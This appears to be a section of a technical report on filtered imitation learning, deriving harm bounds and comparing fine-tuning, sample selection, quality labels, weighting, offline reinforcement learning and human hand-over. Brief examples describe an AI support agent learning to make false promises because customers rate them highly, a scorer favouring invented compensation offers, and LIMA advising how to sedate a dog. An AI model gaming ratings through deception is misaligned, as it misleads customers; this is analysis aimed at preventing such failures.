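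Grades like these may mostly reflect style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on LIMA's examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of one task. On school mathematics problems, the LIMA model gave many wrong answers, yet GPT-4o preferred its responses more often. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites an earlier finding that format and style stop improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. A support model might therefore learn a good style from a few hundred conversations but need many more to handle billing disputes correctly.

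#### Do more examples still help?

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, each with a worked solution by one of Google's Gemini models. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 of these, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety, and compared it with one model trained on a random 1,000 and another trained on the full set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests and one science test.

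| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The chosen set did about as well as the full one on AIME, scoring 50.0 against 53.3, and needed 7 hours of GPU time instead of 394. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is a single problem, and the 95% confidence interval for the full set's advantage runs from −13 to +20 points.

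This filter also selected mainly for hard and varied questions rather than good answers. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct. Choosing questions this way changes which situations the model sees but does little to change how the demonstrator behaves in them, so it uses little of the divergence budget. The main risk is that it leaves out whole kinds of situation.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of questions and the choice of answers separately, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Choosing better questions raised scores by about 4% in mathematics and 6% in programming, compared with random choice. Choosing better answers didn't help. For mathematics, the average score was 41.9 with all 63,200 answers, 41.6 with a random half, and 40.0 with the same number verified by a GPT model. Scores rose with the amount of data,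 and the final dataset of 1.2 million examples outperformed small, carefully chosen sets, including an updated version of the *s1* set.

Part of the disagreement about small datasets comes from the number of passes over the data. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* that, with the same number of model updates, 128 passes over 400 worked solutions beat a single pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points. After one pass, models finished 24% of their answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 passes. A single pass was apparently too little for the model to learn when to stop, so the comparison doesn't show that the other 50,800 solutions were useless.

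When Kopiczko and colleagues allowed four times as many updates, the effect of extra data depended on which teacher model had written the solutions. They measured the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of several attempts. The best result rose from 55.0% to 66.6% with a strong teacher but fell from 54.0% to 49.5% with a weak one. Yet training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones, perhaps because the teacher failed mostly on harder problems.

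For reasoning tasks, more data still helps if the demonstrator is good, and the correctness of the final answer is a poor way to score demonstrations. The finding about correctness may not apply to other kinds of demonstration, because a wrong answer that contains useful working harms an imitator less than a support reply that breaks the law.

#### Rare harmful cases

Pretraining reduces the number of examples a model needs much more reliably for ordinary requests than for rare, dangerous ones. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed a full or partial refusal of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food, it gave advice on using a sedating drug. A developer who stops collecting data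 when average quality levels off could easily miss failures like this.

If fine-tuning reproduces the kept set, the target is still Q_p, whose harm is still at most μ/p. Good pretraining acts much like a smaller L in the bound on the imitator's harm, because it leaves fewer plausible policies. In the earlier example with N = 10,000 and p = 1%, halving L from 10 to 5 would lower the estimation term from 40% to 20%. The selection ceiling is 0.01%, so estimation error would still make up most of the bound.

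The model's behaviour in situations missing from the kept set depends on its pretraining data. The guarantee still holds if the model acts as an ordinary agent would in those situations, which is more likely after pretraining on all the company's conversations than on web text alone.

### Selecting among the model's own samples

The developer can also clone all N demonstrations and select among the model's replies when it is in use. For each customer message, the model generates k candidate replies, a scorer ranks them, and the system sends the best one. The chance that a given reply is among the candidates is at most k times its probability under the model, so selection raises no reply's probability by more than a factor of k. With k = 1/p, the cap is 1/p, the same as for Q_p.

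This cap is relative to the model, not to people. The model learned from N examples, so by the earlier bound with nothing filtered out, its own expected harm is at most 2μ + 4RL/N. Selection can multiply this by 1/p, which gives

expected harm ≤ (2μ + 4RL/N)/p = 2μ/p + 4RL/(pN).

This is the same bound as for filtering first and then training on pN examples. With the looser constant mentioned earlier, both bounds are (3μ + 4RL/N)/p. Training on a hundred times as much data makes the model's errors a hundred times rarer, but selection at 1% can cancel that gain by multiplying the error rate by a hundred.

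In practice, selecting afterwards should often be safer. In the running example, the model's harm before selection is at most about 0.4%. Selection leaves that figure unchanged if the scores are unrelated to the model's harmful errors, and lowers it if the scorer penalises them. Harm approaches the 40% bound only if nearly all the harmful replies get top scores. When a developer filters first, the imitator makes its errors after the selection, so even a good scorer can't screen them out.

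Selecting afterwards also solves the problem of losing most of the hard situations to the filter. The model learns from all 5,000 of the company's hard conversations instead of the ten that passed. Because the candidates all answer the same request, the selection is equally strict for easy and hard requests.

The scorer may score the imitator's errors higher than its good replies. The company has real ratings for its recorded conversations, but no customer has rated the candidates, so it needs a model that predicts ratings. That model is trained on replies written by people and may be badly wrong about replies that no person would write. If the imitator occasionally makes up a generous compensation scheme, the rating model could easily score that reply above every truthful one. The more candidates the system generates, the more likely one of them is to contain such an error.

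This method caps the ratio for only one reply at a time, as a filter on single actions does. The developer can't cap it for a whole conversation by selecting among several complete ones, because a real customer replies only once.

Generating many candidates for every message takes a lot of computation, but a developer can do it once, in advance, and train a second model on the highest-scoring replies. Producing more of these replies takes only computing time, so the second model's own estimation error can be small. However, it will copy any mistakes that received high scores.

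### Asking for the top label

A quality label lets one model learn from good and bad demonstrations without confusing them. The company could mark each conversation as "top 1%", "next 9%" or "the rest", and train the model to predict the agent's replies from the label and the conversation so far. After deployment, the system always supplies the "top 1%" label.

A perfect model would then behave exactly like Q_p, because Q_p is defined as the distribution of behaviour among the top 1%. The μ/p ceiling therefore applies to the ideal version of this method too.

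The worst-case estimation error is also the same as for filtering. Training on all N examples limits the squared Hellinger distance to 2L/N on average over the labels. But the top label has only weight p in that average, so the squared distance for that label can be as large as 2L/(pN). Labels help only if good and bad agents share a lot that the model can learn from everyone, such as vocabulary and product knowledge. The bound doesn't depend on this, but it seems likely for support conversations.

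Many offline reinforcement learning methods use an episode's return as its label. This lets the developer request a higher return than any in the data, which is risky. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) tested two such methods on recordings of a simulated walking figure. When RvS was trained on a dataset of mostly poor episodes, its performance dropped sharply once the requested return was too high. Decision Transformer, which takes returns and situations as separate items in a sequence, didn't have this problem.

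Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was ignoring requests unlike those in its training data. To test this, they merged each return with the situation so that the model could no longer ignore it, and performance dropped in the same way. To fix the problem, they added noise to the return labels of the best episodes, raising them above the highest return in the data, and trained the model to still predict the original actions. Together with a weighting scheme, this improved RvS by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8% on the standard walking and running tasks.

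No Q_p corresponds to a return higher than the best one recorded, so the selection guarantee doesn't apply when a developer requests such a return. Using a few fixed labels avoids this problem as long as the top label occurs in every kind of situation. If very few hard conversations have the top label, the developer should assign labels by rank within each kind of user request.

### Weights instead of a cut-off

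A cut-off gives each kept demonstration a weight of 1/p and every other one a weight of zero. The developer could instead give all demonstrations some weight, with more for the better ones. Nguyen and colleagues prefer this because a strict filter would discard most of the data. They sort episodes into 20 groups by return and draw each group with probability proportional to

f/(f + λ) · exp(−(r* − r)/κ),

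where f is the group's share of the data, r its average return and r* the best return in the data. A smaller κ favours high returns more strongly. A larger λ keeps a small group of exceptional episodes from dominating.

The selection guarantee depends only on the largest weight. If the weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/p, expected harm under the weighted distribution is at most μ/p, by the same proof as for Q_p. The average squared weight is also at most 1/p, so by the usual formula for weighted samples, the data is equivalent to at least pN equally weighted examples. A cut-off gives exactly pN, the minimum under this cap, but also the highest average score.

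Without a cap on the weights, weighting can waste more data than a cut-off does. Suppose scores are normally distributed and weights grow exponentially with the score, fast enough to raise the average score by two standard deviations. All 10,000 demonstrations together are then equivalent to only about 180 equally weighted ones, because a few of the best have enormous weights. A demonstration four standard deviations above the average has about 400 times the average weight. With a cut-off at p = 5.8%, the average score is the same, 580 demonstrations are kept, and harm can rise at most 17-fold.

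Some methods go further and give bad demonstrations negative weight. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one called RIFT, which rewards a model for correct solutions and penalises it for incorrect ones. Penalties use the information in rejected demonstrations directly. But lowering the probability of a bad reply raises the probability of other replies, which may include ones people never give, so the 1/p cap no longer holds.

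### Offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning uses rejected episodes to learn what each action leads to. The conservative version that Kumar and colleagues analyse has three steps:

1. Estimate the reward and the likely next situation for each action from all the recordings.
2. Subtract a penalty from the estimated value of an action, which is larger the fewer times the action appears in the data.
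3. In each situation, choose the action with the highest value after the penalty.

Such an agent can join the good parts of different conversations, which a filter on whole episodes can't do.

Kumar and colleagues compare the two approaches for tasks where the total reward is at most 1, such as tasks that simply succeed or fail. Let S be the number of situations, H the effective length of the task and N the number of recorded steps. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in some situation and how often the data contain it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best policy is at most

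- (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N for behaviour cloning;
- √(C·S·H/N) + C·S·H/N for offline reinforcement learning.

If the demonstrators act perfectly, C is 1 and cloning has the better bound. In that case, no method can achieve a worst-case error below order SH/N without further assumptions. If the demonstrators make mistakes, the first term in cloning's bound never shrinks, however much data the developer collects. With S = 100, H = 100, C = 1.01 and a million steps, the bounds are 0.51 for cloning and 0.11 for reinforcement learning. With 100 million steps, they are 0.50 and 0.01.

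Kumar and colleagues also prove that on long tasks, reinforcement learning from sufficiently noisy data can beat cloning an expert. In their experiments on mazes, robot manipulation and Atari games, reinforcement learning often outperformed cloning, including cloning methods that use the rewards, when rewards were rare or the data were noisy. Results elsewhere are mixed, and Kumar and colleagues cite several studies that favour plain or filtered cloning. They suggest that differences in tuning may explain some of the disagreement.

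This method gives up the selection guarantee, because the agent always takes the action it considers best, even if people take it only once in a thousand times. The penalty protects against uncertainty about the reward, but not against a wrong reward. Suppose the support company's customers give their highest ratings to false promises. Its 10,000 conversations contain only about ten of these promises, so the penalty may keep the agent from copying them. A million conversations contain about a thousand, enough for the agent to become confident that false promises earn high ratings and make one in every conversation where it could. Filtered imitation at p = 10% would make them in at most 1% of conversations, apart from estimation error.

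### Collecting more demonstrations

To keep n examples when using only the best fraction p, the developer needs N = n/p demonstrations. Keeping 1,000 examples requires 10,000 demonstrations at p = 10%, 100,000 at 1% and a million at 0.1%.

The cost of collecting more demonstrations depends on whether people are already doing the task. A company that already records its support conversations has to pay only for storage and ratings. If it had to pay people to produce 100,000 ten-minute conversations, they would need nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. The same number of two-minute robot demonstrations would take more than 3,000 hours, not counting the time to reset the scene.

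If the developer collects 100,000 demonstrations, a milder filter is better for safety, though it lowers the average score of the demonstrations kept. With L = 10 and R = 1, raising p from 1% to 10% reduces the estimation term in the bound from 4% to 0.4% and the selection ceiling from 100 times the base harm rate to 10 times.

Another option is to collect careful demonstrations from the start, as Zhou and colleagues did when they wrote some of LIMA's examples themselves. This replaces D with a better distribution instead of selecting from the old one. If the developer keeps all of these demonstrations, p is 1, and the ceiling is the harm rate of people who are trying to do well. However, Zhou and colleagues describe writing such examples as mentally demanding and hard to scale up.

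### Handing over to a person

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al.) asks for help instead of guessing. This keeps the harm from its own choices within μ/p, as long as the true hypothesis about the demonstrator stays on its list of plausible hypotheses.

To make this list, the imitator ranks its hypotheses by how probable they are given the demonstrations so far. A hypothesis is on the list if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. A smaller α makes the list longer, which makes the imitator safer but increases the number of questions it asks. If the imitator initially assigns probability w to the true hypothesis, the chance that the true hypothesis ever drops off the list is at most α/w.

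Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency with three demanding clients. To recommend a restaurant, an agent randomly chooses four yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a Michelin star, with probabilities that suit the client. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match those probabilities. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses and no demonstrations. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of recommendations.

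The theory guarantees much less than this. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, but in this example the limit is about 2 × 10^50 if all hypotheses start out equally probable. The sum can't exceed the number of steps anyway, so the limit is useless here. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w a weakness, and suggest that it matters less if the imitator first watches many demonstrations, which raise the probability of the true hypothesis. In filtered imitation, the kept set could provide these demonstrations, so a larger kept set would mean fewer questions, with the limit on harm unchanged.

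For neural networks, the nearest practical version is a group of separately trained imitators that hands over to a person when its members disagree. Cohen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which this made an imitator more robust. But networks trained on the same kept set may all make the same mistake, in which case the system would not hand over. In the example of the dead relative's account, they might all disclose the private details.

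If an ordinary human agent takes over rather than one of the best, harm from single decisions can rise by at most μ on top of μ/p. A support company already has people who can take over, but a car in traffic can't wait for a person to respond.

### Data used and guarantee kept

| Method | Demonstrations used | Guarantee kept |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, then clone | pN | μ/p for Q_p; 2μ/p + 4RL/(pN) for the imitator |
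| Pretrain on everything, then fine-tune on the best | all N, then pN | μ/p for Q_p; the imitator's error is usually smaller, but rare cases may still be missing |
| Clone everything, then select among samples | all N | same bound as filtering first, for single replies only |
| Train with labels, then ask for the top one | all N, with the top label on pN | same bound as filtering first, if the top label occurs in the data for that situation |
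| Weights of at most 1/p | all N, worth at least pN | μ/p for the weighted distribution |
| Weights without a cap, or negative weights | all N | no fixed ceiling |
| Offline reinforcement learning | all N | no 1/p ceiling; no protection from a wrong reward |
| Collect more, with p fixed | a larger N | μ/p for Q_p; the estimation term shrinks as 1/N |
| Collect more, with n fixed | n/p | μ/p for Q_p, which rises as p falls; the estimation term stays at 4RL/n |
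| Hand over when imitators disagree | pN, plus answers after deployment | μ/p for the imitator's own choices, if the true hypothesis stays on the list |
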